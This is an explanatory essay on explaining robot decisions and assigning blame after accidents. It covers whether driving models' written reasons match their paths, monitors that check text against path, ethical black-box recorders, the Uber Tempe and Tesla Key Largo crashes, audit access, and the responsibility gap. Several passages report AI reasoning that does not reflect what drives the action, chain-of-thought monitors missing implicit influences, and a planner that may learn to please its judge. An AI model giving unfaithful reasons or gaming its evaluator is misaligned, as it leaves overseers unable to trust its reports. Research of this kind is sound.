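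Even a gentle bend can move a car sideways by several times the size of a typical nudge. Over a distance *s*, a bend of radius *R* moves the car sideways by about *s*²/(2*R*). At 10 metres per second, a car covers 64 m in 6.4 seconds, so a bend with a radius of 500 m shifts it by about 4 m. If most roads in the sample bent this much, half to the left and half to the right, the endpoint would match the text about half the time even if the car carried out every nudge perfectly.

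Bends in the road probably don't fully explain the low score. If a third of the roads were straight enough for the nudge to decide which side the path ended on, a car that always did what it wrote would match in all of those scenes and about half of the rest, or 67% overall. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 46%. The median endpoints of its "left" and "right" paths were also only 0.01 m apart, although real nudges in opposite directions should leave a gap if both groups contain similar bends. However, a car may nudge around an obstacle and return to the middle of its lane within 6.4 seconds, and the endpoint would then not show the nudge even on a straight road. Measuring each path against its lane at every moment would settle the question. Until someone does that, 71 matches out of 155 is poor evidence that the car's path contradicts its stated reason more than half the time.

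AutoVLA may have scored high partly because its test cases were easier. Its left and right paths on DriveLM had median endpoints about 7 m apart, so many were probably turns, which are much easier to detect than nudges. It also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the text and the path. Replacing its decision with one from another scene hardly moved its path. So AutoVLA's text usually matches what the car does but has little influence on it. Alpamayo 1.5's text has more influence on the car's path but scored much lower for matching it.

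### Training a robot to be consistent

Foutter and colleagues tried to train a planner whose text and path agree. Overwriting steps during training is generally impractical, they argue, so they used consistency as a substitute. They trained a critic called Pinocchio to check five links:

1. Does the scene description fit the image?
2. Does the justification follow from the description?
3. Does the decision follow from the justification?
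4. Does the path carry out the decision?
5. Does the path fit the justification?

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the training labels. On a sample of 100 texts, its labels matched the majority view of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy against Gemini's labels was 87%. The researchers then rewarded a planner for accurate paths and for text that Pinocchio classified as consistent.

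On about 20,000 German driving scenes, all five links held in 61.4% of the planner's outputs, compared with 57.5% for a planner rewarded for reasoning similar to an expert's and 43.4% for one rewarded only for accurate paths. But the first planner's average path error was about 4% larger than that of the planner rewarded only for accuracy. Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the results, so part of the gains may reflect the planner learning to produce outputs that Gemini rates as consistent.

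They also had Gemini paint hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, into 66 scenes. Their planner responded correctly in both text and path, with the two properly connected, in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper describes this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes against three. The planner's path responded properly in about 21 scenes and its text in about 12. In at least nine scenes, then, the car reacted to a hazard that its text didn't properly account for, so even after this training the path doesn't depend only on the text.

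Foutter and colleagues state that consistency is necessary but not sufficient to meet their causal definition. A network can produce perfectly consistent text and still compute its path some other way.

### Checking the text against the path

Another approach is to check the model's output while it drives, without changing the model. Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of texts and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator. They first checked whether each text was usable, meaning that it fitted the scene, proposed something safe and made sense. A third of the texts failed, mostly because they described something the images didn't support. Of the 52 texts about following the vehicle ahead, 40 were usable, but only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes were.

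Human annotators judged that 26 of the 100 usable texts didn't match the path. This figure covers every kind of manoeuvre, so it isn't directly comparable with the 71 of 155. The best automatic monitor gave a language model the text, the path and the car's position relative to its lane. It caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms among the 74 matching pairs. Without the lane information, the same language model caught 18 and raised 15 false alarms, often because it mistook a bend for a manoeuvre.

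A mismatch between the written plan and the path is a useful warning. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 matching ones. The method misses cases like those two, in which the car follows its written plan but does so dangerously. The check must also be fast, because Alpamayo 1.5 makes a new plan ten times a second. The only language-based judge that came close to keeping up raised 22 false alarms. All of these tests used recorded outputs, so nobody knows yet whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer.

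Wu and colleagues go further and use the text to choose the movement. Their robot arm writes a plan and generates several candidate movements. A simulator predicts the result of each one, and a separate vision-language model picks the candidate whose result best fits the plan. If the plan is to pick up the soup, the model should not pick a movement that would grasp the cream cheese. On tasks that combine familiar skills in new ways, this method improved performance by up to 15% over earlier methods.

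A monitor like Yu and colleagues' can only detect whether the text and the path agree. Wu and colleagues' method makes the text a cause of what the robot does, since a different plan could change which candidate action is chosen. The method depends on an accurate simulator, a reliable judge and at least one good candidate, and it doesn't explain why the robot wrote that plan.

### Reasons taken from a rule-based planner

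Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to fix the training examples instead in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*. They argue that driving models usually learn from explanations that a person or another model wrote afterwards, and that these may not give the real reason for what the car did. They therefore ran three hand-written planners in simulation and recorded the rules each one applied, the options it considered and the path it chose. They turned these records into text and trained a VLA to produce the text, then the path.

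With three cameras, learning from the detailed text reduced the average path error over three seconds from 0.47 to 0.26 and the share of large misses from 8.3% to 6.4%. This is good evidence that the reasoning contributes to the robot's decisions, at least in simulation.

Gao and colleagues also claim that the reasoning is tied to the movement "by construction". That is true of the hand-written planners, whose records describe the computation that chose the path, but not necessarily of the network that learns from them. In the training examples the text and the path always agree, as *t* and *i* do in the two-weight model, so the network can learn to predict both from the images without using one to produce the other. Edits like those of Manalu and colleagues would show whether the network uses one to produce the other.

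### Rules that the planner cannot ignore

The strongest guarantee that the text affects the decision comes from having something other than the network apply it. Jain and colleagues started with a trained planner that proposes 32 paths and scores them. A separate vision-language model writes a fact sheet about the scene, including traffic lights, the distance to a stop line and the positions of other road users. A hand-written program then rejects any path that conflicts with the sheet, such as one that crosses the stop line at a red light, and the system picks the best-scoring path that remains.

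When this check changes the car's path, the reason is certain without any reruns, because the listed fact ruled out the path the car would otherwise have taken. By contrast, Jain and colleagues gave the same facts to a trained component that re-scored the paths. Removing the facts changed its choice in more than a third of cases, but the path it chose complied with the whole fact sheet only about half the time.

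A faithful reason can still be false. The check changed the path in 1,221 frames of a difficult benchmark, and the stated fact matched the simulator in only 40% of them. The vision-language model also missed about a third of red lights in real images, and the check can't stop the car for a red light the model misses. The check raised the driving score from 41.2 to 43.6. Switching to the planner's next-best path in the same frames, without consulting any facts, scored only 2.0 points lower, and the 95% confidence interval for that difference (−0.1 to 4.2) includes zero. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the difference was a clearer 3.6 points.

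The method also explains only the changes it makes. If the sheet rules out none of the 32 paths, the planner's choice among them is as hard to explain as before.

### What the text is worth after an accident

A robot writes its chain of thought before an accident, so the log, unlike most witness statements, is not written with a lawsuit in mind. But it can leave out what an investigator needs. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 study of language models by Duzan and Cooper Stickland, which found that monitors reading a chain of thought are far worse at detecting an implicit influence on the model's behaviour than one that comes from an explicit instruction. The shortcuts that robots learn are implicit in this sense. For example, nobody told Pomerleau's network to follow the grass, and if it had been able to write a chain of thought, it might well have described the road instead.

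People's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable too, but an investigator can often put a robot, unlike a human driver, back in the same situation with one thing changed. If the log contains "Nudge left due to the trash bin", the investigator can check the images for a bin, erase it and rerun the model enough times to allow for any randomness. If the car then stays in the middle of its lane, the bin affected its path, whether or not the sentence did. If it still nudges left, the sentence was probably wrong, unless something else in the scene would have caused the nudge anyway. To test whether the sentence itself affected the path, the investigator can replace "left" with "right" and compare the result with what a paraphrase produces.

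Without such tests, the text is only a guide to what to erase first, which helps when a scene contains hundreds of things that might have mattered. The text deserves more trust when the robot's design forces the action to depend on it, as Jain and colleagues' fact check does. If the check's log shows that the car gave up its first path because of a red light, that is why it did, even if the street had no traffic lights.

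## Records and replay after an accident

An investigator can erase a trash bin from a car's camera images only if the car saved the images. With a good record, an investigator can also answer many questions without understanding the robot's policy, such as what the sensors measured, which commands the motors received, and whether a person intervened or the power failed.

Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist at the University of the West of England, told Scientific American that after a serious accident it is unacceptable to tell a judge "We just don't understand why the car did that" (*Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*). To make robots less opaque, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously log sensor readings and the robot's internal status.

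### What a recorder would log

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for data recorders in robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with what the robot does. The recorder keeps three kinds of record. The first identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, with contact details. The second gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. The third describes the robot's operation, and can include motor commands and positions, sensor readings, sound clips, camera stills, users' commands and the robot's decisions.

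The draft's sample entry comes from a simple wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors. These are its main fields:

| Field | Logged value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ebbD, ebbT | 2022:04:20, 16:40:20:000 | Date and time |
| actV 001 and 002 | −175.54 and 102.09 | Angles of the left and right wheels |
| irSe 001 to 005, and 008 | 0.05 each | Six infrared sensors |
| irSe 006 | 0.23 | Infrared sensor 6 |
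| irSe 007 | 0.15 | Infrared sensor 7 |
| decC | 0020:obstacle detected | Turning left to avoid an obstacle on the right |
| chkS | CFA3569A | Checksum, for detecting a damaged record |

Sensors 6 and 7 read higher than the others, presumably because they face the obstacle, and the robot turned away from it. If the robot runs a hand-written program, the line of code that triggered the turn can also write "obstacle detected" to the log, so the log records what actually caused the turn.

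The draft makes very little of this compulsory. Apart from the record's size, date and time, an operational record has to contain only the robot's own clock time and a checksum, so a recorder could comply without logging a single sensor reading. (The sample entry itself leaves out the robot's clock time.)

It also suggests logging motors and short-range sensors every two seconds by default, and a camera image every ten. This may be enough for a slow robot, but π0.5 sends its arms 100 target positions in two seconds.

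When the recorder is full, it overwrites the oldest records. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes a planned mock accident in which a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed at home while her care robot, which should have called for help, wanders around aimlessly. If the recorder has room for 400 records and writes one every two seconds, it overwrites every record of the fall in just over 13 minutes as the robot wanders. A recorder could stop overwriting when the robot detects an accident, but this robot may not have detected one.

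Recording everything is expensive, mainly because of the cameras. Eight colour cameras with 2 million pixels each, at three bytes per pixel and 30 frames a second, produce

8 × 2,000,000 × 3 × 30 = 1.44 billion bytes a second

or 1.44 GB. Thirty seconds take up about 43 GB, which fits on an ordinary drive, but an hour takes up more than 5,000 GB. Ordinary video compression would shrink this a lot, but it alters the pixels, and small changes to an image can change what a network does. If the policy shrinks each image to 224 by 224 pixels before using it, the recorder can save those smaller images instead, and 30 seconds take up only about 1.1 GB. They are enough to rerun the policy exactly, but a person who wants to know what was in the street would prefer the originals.

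### A staged accident in Bristol

*Ethical Standards in robotics and AI* (Winfield, 2019) describes plans for mock accidents with care robots, toy robots and driverless cars, with volunteers as the victims, witnesses and investigators. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports a later exercise, held in a mock warehouse in February 2024, that used an exoskeleton, a wearable robot that helps its wearer lift things.

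In the story, a worker called Paul wears the exoskeleton and gets into a scuffle with his colleague Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike accuses Paul of pushing him with the exoskeleton's extra strength, which Paul denies. Paul then goes back to lifting boxes alone, against his manager's advice, and a box falls on his face. He says the exoskeleton stopped responding, but his manager suspects he was upset and made a wrong movement.

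Two investigators, who had not watched the enactment, interviewed everyone and examined a log of the exoskeleton's readings, taken once a second. All the readings went to zero when Paul fell. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power, which was what the organizers had arranged. They were much less sure about the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike, but a fault had kept the muscle sensors' readings out of the log.

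The paper calls the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power loss, but it also recommends adding a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is on and working, because a faulty recorder could also produce a record full of zeros. The recommendation is more convincing than the claim, since the zeros alone could not have established a loss of power, although Paul's testimony supported it.

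The investigators found the readings hard to interpret and wanted a tool to plot or animate them. They also warned that a log can be persuasive even though it records only part of what happened. The exercise is decent evidence that a recorder helps people tell an equipment failure from a human error. But the failure was a loss of power, so the exercise didn't test whether people can use a recorder to explain a learned policy's decisions.

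### Levels of transparency

The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, has a standard for how transparent a robot is, IEEE 7001-2021. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which has separate scales from 0 to 5 for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. On the investigators' scale, each level includes the ones below it. An abbreviated version for robots looks like this:

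| Level | What the robot or its designers provide |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records and plays back the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, users' commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A log in an open or industry standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualize the log |

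In a worked example, an imaginary company decides that level 3 is enough for a hospital vacuum cleaner because the machine has few behaviours and doesn't learn. This implies that a robot with a learned policy should reach level 4, but level 4 is hardest to achieve for such robots. The paper acknowledges that deep networks are a challenge for explainability, and raises the question of whether something is transparent if people can inspect all its parts without understanding the behaviour that emerges.

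A robot that writes a chain of thought could easily fill in the "reasons" field. The draft requires information to be honest, which rules out false statements as well as deceptive ones. An assessor can quickly see whether the log contains reasons, but needs something like a counterfactual test to find out whether they are true.

A robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups, so a robot with a user manual and no recorder would comply. Winfield and colleagues warn that calling a robot "compliant" would be misleading without stating its level for each group.

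The documented uses of the recorder and the standard seem to come mostly from research. Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) describes Winfield's first code for a recorder on the e-puck, a small wheeled robot, and Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that his project had tested recorders on the e-puck and another robot, MIRO. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* used IEEE 7001 to design how a service robot gave people information in one experimental condition. Cars have had separate standards for event data recorders since 2004.

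### What an exact replay needs

A log can show what a learned policy did. To find out why, an investigator usually has to run the policy again, and an exact replay needs several things:

- the software version, since a company may have updated its robots by the time anyone investigates
- the network's weights, which an update can change without touching the rest of the code
- the inputs as the policy received them, including any instruction and joint positions as well as images
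- the memory state, meaning anything the robot carried over from earlier moments, such as the past positions of a pedestrian
- the random seed, the starting number from which the software generates its random numbers
- the timing, because a planner that starts a few milliseconds before a new image arrives will use the old one

Even with all of these, different hardware can give slightly different results, because computers round numbers as they add them and different hardware may add them in a different order. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The difference is usually harmless, but it could occasionally change which fixed step a policy like OpenVLA chooses.

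The 2022 draft has an optional field for the robot's version but none for weights, memory state or random seed, although a manufacturer could add its own fields for them. A log that follows the draft closely may therefore be readable but useless for a replay. The recorder doesn't need to store a network's activations, because an exact replay recomputes them.

An investigator first replays the accident without changing anything. If the policy's actions don't match the logged ones, the replay is missing something, and the investigator can't tell whether a difference in a later replay comes from a change they made or from the missing item.

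### Changing one thing

Suppose a delivery robot swerves into a wall just after a plastic bag blows across its path, and the replay reproduces the swerve. Investigators can then erase the bag and run the replay again, keeping the random seed and everything else the same. If the simulated robot now drives straight on, the bag was a cause of the swerve.

This result is most reliable for the first action that changes. The later images in the log come from a robot that swerved, so they don't show what a robot driving straight on would have encountered. For a car, the gap opens quickly. If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) and the edited replay makes it brake at 7 metres per second squared, its distance from the logged position after *t* seconds is

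½ · 7 · *t*²

If the real car kept a constant speed and the replayed car brakes at 7 m/s², their positions differ by 3.5 cm after a tenth of a second, 3.5 m after one second and 14 m after two. As the gap grows, the recorded images no longer match what the braking car would have seen, so the investigator needs a simulator to generate new ones and has to guess how other people would have reacted. The investigator may therefore be able to establish whether the car would have started to brake, but not whether the pedestrian would have survived.

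### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car with a driving system developed by Uber killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel. At the investigators' request, Uber supplied a playback of the sensor and vehicle data, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses it to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

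| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
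| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 39 mph. The operator had been looking down for five of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors.

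Investigators could also trace the system's behaviour to its design. Whenever the system changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. Its designers had not allowed for jaywalking. When the system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to step in, but the system gave no alert when that second began.

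None of these findings required anyone to understand the classifier. The report doesn't explain why the classifier alternated between "vehicle" and "other", and finding out might have required looking inside it. But Uber could fix the path prediction without knowing why, by keeping an object's earlier positions even when its classification changed.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the one-second delay mattered. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 m from the woman. If it had started braking then, within Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would still have hit her at roughly 31 to 35 mph. So removing only the delay would probably not have prevented the crash, and the failure to predict her path earlier mattered more.

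Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. However, Uber had changed how the system handled earlier positions, jaywalking and emergencies, so the simulation doesn't show which change was responsible. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber's system had switched off, with 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These figures are based on perfectly working sensors and a pedestrian who walks in a straight line at constant speed. Both companies also had an interest in the results.

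### The same log from an end-to-end car

If an end-to-end policy had driven the car, the log would have contained the images, the speed, and the steering and braking commands, but not the columns for classification and predicted path. Investigators could still have established that the operator was looking down, that the woman was within range of the sensors for several seconds, and that the car didn't brake for her. They could not have told from the log whether the policy failed to detect her, mispredicted her path, or detected her and predicted her path correctly but still didn't brake.

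*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claims that a recorder would let an investigator "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision" by logging the internal states of its ethical reasoning. This is plausible for the robots it describes, which have a separate module for that reasoning, but logging the internal states of an end-to-end network would produce millions of unlabelled numbers.

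An exact replay could recover some of what is missing. Investigators could remove the bicycle from the images, or put the woman on a crosswalk, and see whether the car braked. They could also probe the activations for signs of a pedestrian. The design reason would be harder to find. Uber's engineers could explain why they had suppressed braking for a second, but nobody writes such a rule into an end-to-end policy. Investigators would have to examine the training instead, such as how often the recordings included people crossing away from a crosswalk.

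### Who holds the record

In Tempe, the company under investigation also supplied most of the evidence. The NTSB could check part of it against Volvo's control modules, which had recorded some of the same data on the car's motion, and the two records agreed. The 2022 draft standard offers less protection because its checksum uses a non-cryptographic function. The checksum can detect accidental damage, but anyone who deliberately edits a record can calculate a new one to match.

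US law bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so injured people need their own access to the data. *Benavides v. Tesla* shows how hard that access can be to get.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that still required him to watch the road. He bent down to look for his phone and went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Carrier Management (2026). The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

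Within moments of the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" of its data to Tesla's servers and marked its own copy for deletion, Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it didn't have the data. In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the Autopilot computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker. Tesla suggested turning the computer on to see what was there, but the hacker objected because that could trigger updates that would destroy the evidence. He worked from a copy instead, and within minutes found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

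Tesla later said in court that the snapshot had been on its servers all along, although one of its engineers had testified that someone at the company had probably deleted it. The judge didn't find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving it.

The plaintiffs used the data to make a video that showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through Angulo's parked truck. Both sides claimed that the evidence helped them. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road, and the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car should have warned him that the road was ending. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in about 1.9 seconds and 116 feet in 1.3. That leaves a driver little time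 to respond to a warning, but an attentive driver might have noticed the truck before the car detected it, so the timing doesn't settle Tesla's point. Better data could narrow the dispute over what happened, but the jury still had to decide what McGee and Tesla each should have done.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable. It awarded $43 million in compensatory and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it. The award may change, because Tesla's appeal was still pending in July, when a business lobby filed a brief, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls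 and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

### Who may query the model

Even someone with the complete record can't run a replay without access to the policy. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send the system inputs and observe its outputs. *White-box* access adds the system's inner workings, such as weights and activations. *Outside-the-box* access covers information about how developers built and deployed the system, including training data, documentation and internal test results.

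"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors need to do more than query a system. An auditor with white-box access, meaning access to the system's internals, can search more effectively for inputs that make it fail, and one with the developer's documents can design better-targeted tests. The paper also recommends that auditors disclose what access they had, since a clean result means less if they could only send queries.

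The Tempe crash shows why investigators may need more than the ability to query a system. Querying could show whether the car would have braked for a pedestrian without a bicycle. If the car had used an end-to-end network, investigators would have needed white-box access to find out whether it had detected the victim. They could learn of Uber's worry about false alarms only from the company's employees or documents.

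*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access. Querying works for any kind of model, and auditors can choose new tests instead of relying on past records. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This is too optimistic for a robot, partly because each action changes the next input, which a tester may have to simulate.

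The guarantee also depends on querying the software version that was running at the time of the accident. If Uber had given investigators access only to its September 2018 software, their tests would have shown the car braking for the woman in time.

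## Whether opaque robots leave nobody responsible

Investigators may not find out why a robot hurt someone even if they have the right software version, a complete log and full access to the weights. Some philosophers think there may be nobody we can fairly blame in such cases. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave this situation its name.

Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, the robot dog Sony had sold since 1999, that keeps changing its walk to improve its performance. It finds that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the apartment and injures a small child. Sony's engineers didn't program the gallop, and the child's parents only switched the robot on.

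### The argument

Matthias doesn't number his premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. We can justly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't predict what it will do in a given situation, so they don't have enough control over it.
3. Nobody else has that control.
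4. Therefore we can't justly hold anybody responsible for what the machine does.

An ordinary machine's operating manual determines who is responsible, because it specifies what the machine will do and so passes control from the maker to the operator. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If it burns the house down in normal use, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. No manual can divide responsibility this way for a machine that keeps changing its own behaviour after the sale.

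Matthias thinks society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do jobs like planetary exploration or automated diagnosis. He wants a moral and legal solution to the responsibility gap, but doesn't propose one.

### How developers lose control

To support the premise about prediction, Matthias describes how programmers have gradually given up control:

| How the developer gets a program | What the developer no longer controls |
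|---|---|
| Writes it line by line | Nothing, so every error is the programmer's |
| Writes facts and rules from which the system draws conclusions | The order in which the program runs |
| Trains a neural network | What the program knows, which the developer can only infer from tests |
| Lets the network keep learning in use | When the errors stop, because the machine learns by making them |
| Evolves a program | The code itself, because the machine "programs itself" |
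| Sends the machine out on its own | Whether anyone is there to step in |

According to Matthias, designers have less control over genetic programming than over neural networks. The designer of a network still chooses its architecture and what its inputs and outputs mean. In a simpler genetic algorithm, which might evolve a list of left and right turns through a maze, the designer still chooses which symbols the list can contain. With genetic programming, he writes, the designer loses "even this minimal amount of control".

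This last step is wrong. Hein and colleagues chose the parts and the score for their search, and they could read the programs that won. A developer who didn't write *l* − *r* can still check it and refuse to install it. Careful reading can make up for much of what the developer loses by not having written the program.

Matthias's argument is stronger for robots that keep learning in use, because even a thorough test becomes outdated when the robot changes. But a policy like π0.5 normally keeps the same weights until its developers release an update, so they can test the exact program that will run, which Sony could not do with the galloping dog.

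### Does one have to foresee the gallop?

Nobody at Sony could have predicted that the dog would gallop into this child on this day, but blame doesn't normally require such a specific prediction. We blame a builder who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street because he could predict that he would hit someone, even though he couldn't predict whom.

The same is true of a fleet. Suppose tests show that a company's cars wrongly pass one in every 1,000 stopped school buses, and the fleet encounters 5,000 stopped buses a week. The company can't say which buses its cars will pass, but it should expect about five wrongful passes a week, and the chance of a week with none is less than 1%. Matthias rejects statistics of this kind because they don't guarantee that the machine won't make errors. But the company doesn't need a guarantee to know what risk it is choosing when it sends the cars out.

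A better defence of Matthias is that learned policies can produce *kinds* of failure that nobody foresaw. Pomerleau knew that his network might make mistakes, but not that it would swerve at a bridge. Waymo's give-way feature did no harm until the company changed a different part of the software. Perhaps these makers could have foreseen only that something might go wrong. Everyone who makes anything can foresee that much, so it can't be enough for blame, but requiring makers to foresee the exact mechanism would excuse nearly everyone who trains a network.

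A sensible middle position is that makers should foresee enough to take a useful precaution. Sony needed to foresee that a moving robot might run into a child, but not that the robot would gallop. A speed limit would have made every gait safer. Pomerleau didn't foresee the bridge, but he took the precaution of sitting where he could grab the wheel.

### Employers, animals and the decision to deploy

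Matthias's first premise is hard to reconcile with laws that already hold people responsible for behaviour they only loosely control. In many legal systems, an employer has to pay when an employee negligently injures someone at work, and the owner of a dangerous animal has to pay when it attacks, even if neither could have predicted the harm.

Matthias could reply that this is a duty to pay, which someone can have without being to blame. If a courier runs over a cyclist, for example, the courier company may have to pay even though its shareholders aren't to blame for the driving. This reply works, but it narrows his conclusion, because it separates moral responsibility from legal liability, and he says at the start that he will treat moral and legal responsibility, including liability, together. He can then claim only that some harms are nobody's fault, which leaves open whether somebody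 has to pay.

The premise that nobody else has control leaves out the people who decide to deploy the robot. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without properly advertising its dangers. He calls this "a different point", and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. That could be true of a rover on Mars, where a signal from Earth takes 20 minutes to arrive. It's harder to believe of a robotaxi near a school, since Waymo could have kept its cars off Austin's roads during the hours the school district requested.

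Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for what autonomous robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. It would ensure that someone answers for the harm, but it wouldn't make that person guilty, just as a mother who volunteered to serve her son's prison sentence wouldn't become guilty of his crime. An executive who had accepted this responsibility would still probably ask harder questions before a launch.

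### Weapons that choose their targets

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about war. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned, and it has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge.

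Sparrow considers whether to blame the programmers, the commander or the machine. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, he compares them to parents whose children have left home. The commander sent the aircraft out but didn't choose the target. Nobody can punish the machine unless it can suffer. Sparrow believes a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Matthias, by contrast, expects people to go on using learning machines.

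One objection is that we hold an officer responsible for a bombardment he ordered even when the artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the weapons that existed when he wrote, but he thinks future weapons will be different because they will choose their own targets. He compares them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be responsible for what they do.

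Sparrow's responsibility gap comes from autonomy, not opacity. If a robot arm swings left because a random number fell below zero, nobody could have predicted the movement, but the arm didn't choose its goal any more than a stray shell does. By Sparrow's reasoning, the person who deployed the arm is still responsible. A machine that did choose its own targets would create the gap even if engineers could read all its reasons.

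Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can solve the problem of nobody being responsible. This suggests that Sparrow is wrong to look for a single culprit. Sparrow later argued that using autonomous weapons, unlike using accepted ones, fails to show respect for enemy combatants. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that there is no such difference.

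### Four gaps and three duties

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several gaps. They call his the *culpability gap*, in which nobody deserves blame for a harm. In a *moral accountability gap*, people can't explain their actions to one another, as when a doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a computer's diagnosis. In a *public accountability gap*, officials can't explain a decision to citizens, perhaps because a private contractor keeps the software secret. In an *active responsibility gap*, which can exist before anything goes wrong, engineers or managers don't realize that preventing harm is their job, or aren't able or motivated to do it.

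They also deny that learning machines created the culpability gap. In a large organization, so many people can contribute to a decision that none of them could have foreseen or prevented the result. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. A driverless car adds more contributors, including the carmaker, the software supplier, the people who provide training data and the regulator.

Other philosophers think the culpability gap is nothing to worry about. Simpson and Müller, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe them, point out that a bridge can collapse even though its builders took every reasonable precaution. We accept that nobody is to blame in that case, and Simpson and Müller would accept the same for robots if their makers keep the risk as low as technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that it's an open question whether anyone can set standards of reasonable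 care for AI as we do for bridges. This seems right, but it's a reason to work out the standards rather than to conclude that nobody can be at fault.

After a robot accident, it also helps to ask separately who is to blame, who has to explain and who has to pay.

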